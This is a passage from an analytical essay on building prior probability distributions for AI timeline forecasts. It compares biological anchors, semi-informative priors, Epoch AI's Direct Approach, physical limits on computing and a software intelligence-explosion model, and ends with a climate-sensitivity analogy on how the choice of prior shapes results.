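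Davidson set those weights by intuition, and he says he sometimes adjusted the inputs when the resulting probability seemed unreasonable. Such adjustments are sensible, but they let the modeller's overall opinion about dates influence the result again. The result therefore depends more on what Davidson knew in 2021 than the story of the isolated person suggests.

### Whether the trials mean anything

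A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the report, considered the framework useless because calendar years of research are not separate attempts at AGI, each with its own chance of success. The commenter saw no clear-cut "first trial", so it made no sense to give one a probability and let it determine everything that follows.

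Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic but argues that the method doesn't depend on them. The formula describes a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and a forecaster could choose that distribution without mentioning trials. If M stands for 1/p − 1, the chance of success within the first m years is m/(m + M), which reaches 50% when m = M. So p = 1/300 means a median wait of 299 years from 1956, with a 10% chance of success within 33 years and a 90% chance within about 2,700. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades their annual chances were within a factor of two of the original formula's.

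This answers the objection to the mathematics but makes the weakness of the inputs more obvious. Choosing p amounts to choosing the median wait in 1956, and few people would feel able to say whether that should have been 100 years or 1,000.

The framework also leaves out any evidence of how close AI is to the goal. If a forecaster thinks AGI still hasn't arrived at the end of 2026, the last six years count as six more failures, and the annual chance falls from 1/364 to 1/370. That would be an absurd forecast after six years of rapid progress, but it is useful as a prior because the forecaster can still apply the capability data from those years without counting it twice.

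### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, also for Open Philanthropy, used more information. It forecasts "transformative AI". In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

Cotra measured the difficulty of building transformative AI by the number of arithmetic operations needed to train it. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took about 10²³ operations. Nobody knew the number for transformative AI, but human intelligence offers two reference points.

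The low end of the range is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* describes the high end as the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, which is at least fifteen orders of magnitude more. Evolution produced human intelligence, so repeating it should be enough, but this total isn't a strict upper limit because a simulation would also have to compute the environment the animals lived in.

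Most of Cotra's other anchors lie between these two. They assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and estimate the computation needed to train it from the known relationship between a network's size and the amount of data it needs. The estimate depends heavily on how long the system must act before it finds out whether it did well. Training takes millions of times more computation if that feedback takes months or years than if it takes seconds.

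Turning this into a distribution over years took several steps, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains for general readers. Cotra gave each anchor a spread of possible requirements, assuming the algorithms of 2020, and combined the anchors using subjective weights. She then projected how much computation the largest training run could use in each future year:

effective computation = spending × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

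The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the combined distribution that lies below that year's effective computation. Building the system could take longer.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares Cotra's best guess with her own conservative and aggressive versions.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
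| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |
| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

All three columns come from the same model and author, so the 50-year gap between the medians is due entirely to judgements about the inputs. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* said the method's many assumptions made it less reliable, but still judged it the best available for estimating when transformative AI would arrive.

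### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years later Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 and her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%, which triples the odds. Only some of her reasons involved new results. The first reason she listed was that she had lowered her threshold for what the AI had to do. She had been imagining AI that could do nearly all remote work, particularly scientific research, and now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since such a system would soon produce better ones. She also decided that early transformative systems might not need to learn new skills efficiently, so training on short tasks, which takes less computation, might suffice. And she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

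Her other reasons were observations. Larger models had kept improving, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

A forecaster who wants a prior that excludes the results of 2020 to 2022 could keep the corrected price, which is a fact about 2020, and drop the benchmark surprises. The lower bar is harder to classify, because somebody could have argued for it in 2020, but Cotra might not have been persuaded without watching language models learn to write code. She didn't say how many years each reason shifted her forecast, so nobody can separate their effects exactly. The 2020 version is the safer prior for anyone who plans to update on later models.

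### What algorithmic progress did to the forecast

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander compared Cotra's 2020 forecast with what had happened since, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks Cotra was right that progress would come from scaling up computation and would be fairly smooth. She was also close on spending and the price of computing. Her main error was underestimating the gain from better algorithms. She put it at about 30% a year, while later estimates by Epoch AI put it at 200%, a threefold gain each year.

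Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of six image-recognition models. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early model called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main component of the model.

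On a log scale, her adjustment explains less than a third of the error. The study itself implied a gain of only 1.7 times a year. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's inputs implied that effective computation would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, with spending and hardware contributing a factor of about 2.8. To show how much algorithmic progress matters, the table keeps the 2.8 fixed and varies only the rate of that progress. Its last row uses a more recent estimate of about sixfold a year, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

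| Source of the algorithmic gain | Gain per year | Total growth per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Image-recognition study, unadjusted | 1.7× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Epoch AI | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 17× | 10 |

Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected spending growth to slow eventually, but the calculation reproduces most of the effect that Alexander reports. He cites a report card by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into a version of the model Davidson published in 2023, which allows for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the median from 2043 to 2030. Crox's figures also include faster growth in computing power, partly because companies have been training their models for longer, but algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference in growth rates.

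Anthropic has since released figures that point the same way. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes the later stages of training, though a commenter replied that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

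To place a training run of 10²⁶ operations on Cotra's scale, a forecaster has to convert it to 2020 algorithms by multiplying by six years of algorithmic gains. If algorithms became 1.3 times as efficient each year, the run is equivalent to 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At three times a year it is equivalent to 7 × 10²⁸, and at six times a year to 5 × 10³⁰. So even someone who knows exactly how much computation a company used can be uncertain by four orders of magnitude about how far along the range AI has come.

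The rate may not stay constant either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

The model's new median of 2030 isn't a pre-data prior, because it uses the corrected growth rate, which Ho and colleagues derived from benchmark scores by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. Updating it on the same scores would count them twice. Using the AI Futures Project's model as a prior and then updating on METR's time horizons would also be double counting.

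The 2020 model would make a better prior if it kept its old central values but with much more uncertainty around them. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised Cotra for using single values instead of distributions for the main growth rates. Partly as a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Cotra had described her estimate of algorithmic progress as barely researched, so a wide distribution for it would have been justified even in 2020.

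### Whether the anchors themselves were right

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the computation required was the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. The anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days, is near the average, and using it alone would barely change the forecast.

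He is also encouraged that correcting one or two growth rates produces a date that looks reasonable today. This is weak evidence for the anchors, because it compares the model with current opinion and not with the arrival of AGI. Many combinations of requirement and growth rate also give the same date. For example, growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes just under 12 years at Epoch AI's overall rate of 10.7 times a year, as does growth of nine orders of magnitude at 5.9 times a year.

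David Schneider-Joseph, a reader, raised a more specific problem in a comment that Alexander republished in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about two and a half orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet even at Cotra's own rate of progress, algorithms improve by more than two orders of magnitude in twenty years, and if their efficiency triples every year, they improve by more than nine. Since her estimate can't reflect a change of that size, she should have given it a much wider range than one order of magnitude in either direction.

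### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In May 2023 Epoch AI released an interactive model called the Direct Approach, which works much like Cotra's but doesn't use biology. It uses scaling laws, the regular relationships between the computation used to train a language model and the errors the model makes in predicting text. The Direct Approach extends these relationships to estimate how much computation it would take to train a language model to write long texts that nobody could tell from a person's. It then projects when someone could afford that much computation. With Epoch AI's default inputs, which extend past trends and don't represent its staff's overall views, the median year for transformative AI is 2036.

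The growth rates can come from forecasters instead of trends. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for several of these rates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 making forecasts and debating them in teams. They submitted their last forecasts by 31 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar put their answers into the model in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, written with the institute, and compared the results with the same groups' direct forecasts about transformative AI.

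| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic gain per year | 1.6× to 4.5× | 1.2× to 1.6× | 1.4× to 1.7× |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Annual growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median year from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | | 3.75% | 16% |

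(The cost is for 2023 in Epoch AI's column and for 2024 in the others. The ranges are 80% intervals for Epoch AI and 90% intervals for the forecasters.)

The forecasters' inputs delayed the median by 16 to 29 years, mostly because they expected spending to grow slowly. Some teams argued that the cost of training had stayed at around $10 million for years, or that technology companies were cutting back. They could not have known what GPT-4 cost. If Epoch AI's estimate is right that GPT-4's training run had cost $50 million by August 2022, that run had already exceeded the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024.

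Even with these cautious inputs, the model's probabilities are far above the direct answers. To raise a probability from 3.75% to 53%, a superforecaster would need evidence 29 times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2070 as if it doesn't. For the experts, the factor is about 10. Hadshar found almost the same results from the model (54% and 64%) using only people who had answered both sets of questions, so the gap isn't due to different people answering each set. The gap also appears with Cotra's model, which gives about 35% by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

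### Which answer should serve as the prior

Part of the gap comes from comparing different events. The model estimates when developers could afford enough computation, while the direct question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. Regulation, a shortage of robots or slow adoption could keep growth below 15% even if AI could do most work. When the question was about AGI, meaning AI that is cheap and can fully replace human labour or has a comparable effect, the answers for 2070 rose to 13% and 25%.

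If such growth requires enough computation, dividing the forecasters' probability of growth by their probability that developers could afford the computation gives the implied chance of growth once they can. This is 3.75/53, or 7%, for superforecasters and 16/65, or 25%, for experts. Obstacles outside AI might explain the 25%, but the 7% is hard to explain that way. More likely, the superforecasters didn't believe the model's estimate of how much computation is enough. Comments during the tournament suggest the same, according to Hadshar.

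The direct answers are also inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of 15% growth by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same mistake, giving 16% and 10%. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. People who had thought the matter through would not give such different answers to similar questions, so the 3.75% figure can't be very precise.

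One advantage of the inputs is that they are closer to things forecasters can look up, such as the cost of a training run. But Epoch AI supplied the step from those inputs to a date. The 53% holds if the superforecasters are right about spending and algorithms and Epoch AI is right about everything else, so it would be wrong to describe it as the superforecasters' view.

Models don't always give earlier dates than direct judgement. When Epoch AI compared the two kinds of forecast, it gave biological anchors half the weight among the models and semi-informative priors 28%. The weighted average of the models had a median of 2089, while the judgement-based forecasts, which included the forecasting site Metaculus and the 2022 survey of AI researchers, mostly had medians between 2039 and 2059. Always trusting one kind over the other would therefore move a prior earlier in some cases and later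 in others. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster regrets trusting intuition over a self-built model that predicted human-level language models by 2030, but that is a single case, and people are more likely to write about a model they wish they had believed.

The choice should depend on what the forecaster wants to predict. Benchmark scores and time horizons are much more informative about what AI can do than about economic growth, so the growth question is the wrong starting point for predicting a capability milestone. The fairest comparison there is between the model's output and the direct answers about AGI. These disagree about whether a certain amount of computation is enough, so the forecaster should average their probabilities, as with survey respondents who disagree about how AI will develop. With equal weights, the chance by 2070 is 33% using the superforecasters' numbers and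 45% using the experts'. Equal weights are a judgement, but they give both views enough probability for later data to shift the forecast towards either one. To forecast economic growth, the forecaster can start from the same capability prior and multiply it by a separate estimate of how likely growth is to follow.

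## Ranges from physical limits

Biological anchors and the Direct Approach estimate how much computation advanced AI needs. A forecaster can also estimate how far chips and algorithms could improve before they hit a limit. A bound derived from the laws of physics doesn't depend on any benchmark score, so it is pre-data for every measurement of AI. Most published limits on AI progress, however, rely more on engineering judgement than on physics.

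### Hard and effective limits

A hard limit follows from a physical law, while an effective limit is a judgement about how far engineering could go in practice. The most important hard limit for computing is Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

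Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, converts Landauer's limit into a limit on chips' energy efficiency. An 8-bit arithmetic operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. Forethought rounds the total to 10, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips at the time performed about 10¹³ per joule, so they had room to improve by about six and a half orders of magnitude.

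Physics sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit, but the figure of 10 bits per operation is a guess about how efficient a circuit could be. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, started instead from the kind of transistor that chips use today. They assumed that one operation takes 30 to 3,000 transistor switches, that each switch uses at least ten times Landauer's minimum, and that charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. Their central estimate for 16-bit numbers was 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Forethought uses this figure for the current technology, so about four of its six orders of magnitude depend on kinds of chips that nobody makes yet. Reversible computing could in theory be more efficient than Landauer's limit allows,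 because the limit applies only to computers that erase information.

A forecaster can justify giving zero probability to anything beyond a hard limit if they state which machines the limit covers. Beyond an effective limit, they can justify a low probability but not zero, because the people who set the limit may have overlooked a possible design.

Neither kind of limit shows which of the remaining values are likely. Ho and colleagues calculated that a year-long training run using as much energy as the whole world consumed in 2021 could perform about 10³⁵ operations on chips at their central estimate of the efficiency limit, or about 10⁴⁰ on chips at Landauer's limit. Kaplan's figure for most of the 2026 Claude models was below 10²⁶. If someone spread their probability for next year's largest run evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10²⁶ and the limit, their median would be 3 × 10³⁰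 operations with the first limit and 10³³ with the second. Both medians are absurd because a limit gives no information about how fast anyone will approach it.

### Transistor size and GPU performance

A limit is more useful when a well-measured trend is approaching it. According to Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*, the performance of GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, has doubled about every two years, mainly because transistors have shrunk and manufacturers have put more processing cores on each chip. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted trends in these two features to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, then extended them until transistors could shrink no further.

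Physics limits how small a working transistor can be. At a few nanometres, electrons tunnel through barriers meant to stop them, and thermal noise makes switches unreliable. The researchers treated 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, as a hard boundary. Their prior for the size at which shrinking will stop is 0.5 nanometres plus a lognormal quantity with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 0.5. This gives a median of 1.5 nanometres, with 97% of the probability below 3 and less than 0.1% below 0.7. Physics determined the lower edge of this distribution, and the researchers used their judgement for the rest, drawing on published estimates but giving little weight to laboratory prototypes that might be too unreliable to mass-produce.

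Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each. The researchers assumed that designers could reduce each core to a little above the historical minimum of 600,000 transistors. Their median dates for the two limits are 2030 and 2033, and they expected performance to level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second.

If performance doubles every two years, the tenfold uncertainty about the final level adds less than seven years of uncertainty about when performance will reach it. Even a rough limit can therefore give a fairly narrow range of dates if the growth rate is well known and steady.

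The forecast covers only conventional 32-bit arithmetic. AI developers mostly train models with less precise numbers on specialised circuits, and the H100 already performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second that way. The forecast also leaves out 3D chip designs and technologies that don't use today's transistors. In comments on the LessWrong version, *Predicting GPU performance*, one of the researchers said they had also wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found prices hard to estimate. Performance per dollar matters more for AI forecasts than performance alone, since it determines how much computation a company can buy.

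People have also long predicted the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* repeats a joke that the number of people who predict it doubles every two years. The industry's roadmap bases its warning on the minimum useful size of a transistor. That is a better reason than the difficulty of making small transistors, but a minimum size limits only one way of getting more computation.

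### How much room is left

Forethought's note considers three ways to increase effective computation: better software, better chip technology and more chips.

| | Orders of magnitude left | Physics and measurements | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | 6 | Energy needed to erase a bit; efficiency of current chips | Bits erased per operation; how close engineers can get to the limit |
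| Chip production, on Earth | 5 | Available sunlight; AI's current electricity use | AI's eventual share of all energy |
| Chip production, with solar power in space | 14 | The sun's total output | The same share; whether anyone could capture all of it |
| Software | 12 | Rough estimates of the brain's computation | Computation needed to train expert-level AI; possible gains beyond the brain |

The estimate for chip production starts from AI's share of the world's electricity in early 2025, which Forethought put at 0.1% to 0.3%. That share could grow 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another factor of a billion. The sun's output is a physical ceiling, but the 10% to 30% share is an assumption about how much energy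 people will want for other things. A forecaster who reuses these figures has to update the starting point, because the remaining room for growth shrinks as AI uses more electricity.

Gains from the three sources multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. The total is 18 for software and chip technology, 23 with chip production on Earth, and 32 with all the sun's energy. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the software figure as 13 in its summary and 12 in the main text, which is consistent with how rough the estimate is.

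The software estimate has the weakest connection to physics. It starts from the lowest biological anchor, the 10²⁴ operations a brain performs in its first 30 years. Forethought assumed that training an AI as capable as top human experts, which it called GPT-6, would take 10²⁹ operations. Matching the brain's learning efficiency would therefore be an improvement of five orders of magnitude.

Forethought got 10²⁹ operations by assuming that training runs would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That now looks too high. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. If 100,000 GPUs, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran at 40% of capacity for three months, the run took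 about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. If expert-level AI turns out to need about 10²⁷, the gap to the brain is three orders of magnitude instead of five, and the central estimate for software falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 10.

The rest of the software estimate comes from a list of ways to learn more efficiently than a brain. Davidson, who also wrote the report on semi-informative priors, compiled the list with Houlden for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

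| Possible improvement on the brain | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a network of its size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
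| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

The first row has the most detailed reasoning. According to a rule derived from language models, a network should see about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, if each second counts as one. By the same rule, a better-proportioned network could match the brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains. The second row is based on people spending at most about eight hours a day on focused learning. For most of the other rows, Davidson and Houlden describe how the gain could arise and then guess its size.

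The low estimates multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some rows might count the same gain twice. Forethought's note adds these 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to the 5 needed to match the brain, which gives a range of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

### How a limit enters a forecast

Davidson and Houlden used their limit in a model of what would happen after AI takes over AI research. They assumed that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and that its computing power stays fixed. Better software then makes the AI researchers more productive, and they improve the software further.

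In the model, software "doubles" when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. The time each doubling takes depends on the time the previous one took:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and p measures how much adding more researchers speeds up the work. If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last.

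Without a limit, this formula gives an impossible result. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that the AI researchers make progress about eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. With r = 2.5 and p = 0.3, each later doubling takes 12% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into just over three months.

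To prevent this, the model lowers r by the same amount at every doubling so that it reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating much earlier, when r falls below 1. If r starts at r₀ and the limit is D orders of magnitude away, acceleration ends after

D × (1 − 1/r₀)

orders of magnitude. The table shows the results for the lowest, middle and highest limits.

| Starting value of r | Limit 6 away | Limit 11 away | Limit 16 away |
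|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

The limit therefore affects the forecast long before software gets near it, because of the assumption that returns decline steadily. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns could collapse early if further gains need huge experiments, or stay close to their current level until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit.

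The model randomly draws thousands of input combinations. The initial speed-up ranges from 2 to 32 times, and r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. To estimate the distance to the limit, Davidson and Houlden started from a training run of 10²⁸ operations, which leaves four orders of magnitude to reach the brain's efficiency. They widened this to a range of 2 to 6, added 4 to 10 for gains beyond the brain, and spread the probability evenly over the resulting 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The model counts each order of magnitude as a year of AI progress because effective computation has recently grown about tenfold a year.

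| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Chance of it happening within a year | Chance of it happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The limit is always at least six years of progress away, so it hardly affects the chance of three years' progress, but it strongly affects the chance of ten. In 40% of the simulations, the limit is less than ten orders of magnitude away, which makes ten years of progress impossible whatever the other inputs are. Using the online version, Lukas Finnveden found that removing the limit raised the chance of ten years' progress to about 60%, roughly the probability that r starts above 1. Keeping the limit but holding r constant until software reached it gave 33%.

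Even these experiments understate the limit's influence, because Davidson and Houlden also used the limit to estimate the starting value of r. Their evidence from past progress suggested 1.7, but they reduced this to 1.2 because they expected software to improve by another three orders of magnitude by 2030, out of the ten they thought remained before the limit. If 16 remained, the same calculation would give 1.4. A variant of the model that starts from present-day AI drops this adjustment, places the limit 9 to 19 orders of magnitude away, and gives a 32% chance of ten years' progress in one year.

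Converting orders of magnitude into years adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of yearly software progress by almost an order of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden also assume that software accounts for half of recent progress. Software alone would then have to improve six times as fast as usual to deliver three years of total progress in one year. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that the share is more like 60% or 80%. At 70%, 4.3 times as fast would be enough.

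These recent growth rates are also measurements of AI progress, so a forecast expressed in years of recent progress is not pre-data, even if the limit mostly is.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later model from the AI Futures Project, focuses on how well AI chooses and interprets experiments, and it allows computing power to grow. But AI capabilities in this model also level off at "the limits of intelligence", so someone still has to decide where those limits are.

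### The dispute over the software limit

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson and Houlden's paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million times. Known physical limits barely constrain the number, and the commenter found no argument in the paper that narrowed it. The commenter also worried that casual readers would take the equations and simulations as evidence for a forecast that depended mainly on guesses.

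Davidson replied that he had asked interviewees to suggest possible improvements on the brain and guess the size of each, and then had others review the results. He agreed that the real uncertainty was much larger than his range, which would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes. He thought another week of research and interviews could substantially improve the estimate. But he rejected the claim that the paper contained no evidence about the limit, since the interviews could have turned up no large improvements on the brain and instead turned up several. He also argued that ten orders of magnitude was a large gain by historical standards, comparable to the whole improvement in computing hardware.

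Finnveden challenged the upper end of the range. An earlier version of the paper added the high estimates up to 12 orders of magnitude and then reduced the total to 10, but he pointed out that they added up to 14. He wasn't sure that even 14 was too high for arbitrarily advanced technology, since the cost of transistors had fallen by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. He also questioned the paper's comparison with the past. The largest well-documented software gain, about two orders of magnitude, measures how much less computation developers need to match an old model's performance, but the limit concerns how much more capable a model they could train with the same computation, where there may be far more room for improvement.

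Davidson accepted the correction and agreed that the historical comparison was weaker than he had thought. He kept the limit at 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain in the main results but reran the model with 16. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years' progress rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of 15 years' progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

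He also drew a comparison with the brain's energy efficiency. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ operations from each joule, about six orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit. If evolution left that much room for improvement in energy efficiency, 14 orders of magnitude in learning seems high but not wildly so. But the analogy is loose, because Landauer's limit applies to the energy a computation uses, not to how much a system can learn from that computation.

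The critics are right that nothing in physics justifies ending the range at 16 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who uses this model as a prior should extend the range, with probability falling gradually, and should rely much more on the three-year result than on the ten-year one. Early data would reveal little about where the limit is. In the model, one order of magnitude of progress lowers r by 17% if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away and by 6% if it is 16 away. Researchers would struggle to detect that difference because their current estimates of r range over a factor of nine.

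## How to spread probability within a range

To turn a pair of limits into a prior, the forecaster still has to decide how likely each value between them is. When Davidson and Houlden modelled how much software could still improve, they spread their probability evenly over orders of magnitude, and a different distribution would have changed their forecast.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that the doubling time of AI time horizons lies between 2 and 20 months. There are at least three ways to spread probability evenly over that range. The forecaster can give equal probability to each month of doubling time (a flat prior), to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, such as 2 to 4 months and 4 to 8 months (a log-flat prior), or to equal steps in the growth rate, measured in doublings per year.

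| Probability spread evenly over | Median (months) | Chance above 8 months | If the range were 2 to 40 | If the range were 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times | 11 | 67% | 84% | 63% |
| Their logarithms | 6.3 | 40% | 54% | 31% |
| Growth rates | 3.6 | 17% | 21% | 8% |

Doubling times of 2 to 20 months correspond to growth rates of 6 to 0.6 doublings a year, and 8 months corresponds to 1.5. Rates below 1.5 cover 0.9 of the 5.4 doublings a year that the range spans, or 17%. A flat prior on doubling times puts more than half its probability above 10 months, although those values cover only a ninth of the range of growth rates.

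The log-flat prior gives the same answer for doubling times and growth rates, since taking a reciprocal only reverses the sign of the logarithm. It suits a quantity that people know only to within some factor. But it still depends on where the range ends, and it gives no probability to values outside it. A long-tailed prior's probability falls off slowly beyond the likely values, so strong data can still move the forecast there.

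### Flat priors on climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have argued over these choices since at least 2005 in estimating climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from doubled carbon dioxide. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, using early climate models and physical reasoning. Carbon dioxide alone would cause about 1°C of warming, and the extra water vapour in warmer air roughly doubles that. The effect of clouds was much less certain, and still is. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) points out that Charney's panel did not say how probable its range was. The IPCC was still using the same figures as its "likely" range in 2013.

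In the 2000s researchers began to estimate climate sensitivity from observations. Many used a flat prior, which they thought expressed ignorance, and many found a chance of more than 5% that the sensitivity exceeded 6°C. Annan and Hargreaves (2006), in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, attributed these high probabilities to the priors. A flat prior from 0 to 20°C gives a 70% chance of more than 6°C before anyone has looked at the data. Even a flat prior from 0 to 10°C gives a 40% chance, and makes the sensitivity more than twice as likely to fall outside Charney's range as inside it.

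Observations do not correct this because of what they measure. The sensitivity S is

S = 3.7 / λ

where 3.7 is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, and λ is the feedback parameter, the additional heat that the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. Observations give λ with a roughly normal error. They can't quite exclude a λ near zero, which would mean an enormous sensitivity. As S rises, the likelihood therefore levels off above zero, and a flat prior with no upper end would give infinite total probability. The analyst has to cut the range off somewhere, and the result depends on the cut.

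Suppose a measurement of λ gives 2.3 with a standard error of 0.7. These values reproduce the range that Annan and Hargreaves reported for their long-tailed prior. The most likely sensitivity is then 1.6°C, and all the differences in the table come from the prior.

| Prior | Chance above 6°C before the data | Chance above 6°C after the data | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in S, 0 to 10°C | 40% | 7% | 6.9°C |
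| Flat in S, 0 to 20°C | 70% | 14% | 12°C |
| Flat in S, 0 to 50°C | 88% | 23% | 34°C |
| Flat in λ, S from 0.37 to 10°C | 3% | 0.5% | 3.2°C |
| Long-tailed, centred on 2.5°C | 15% | 1% | 4.2°C |

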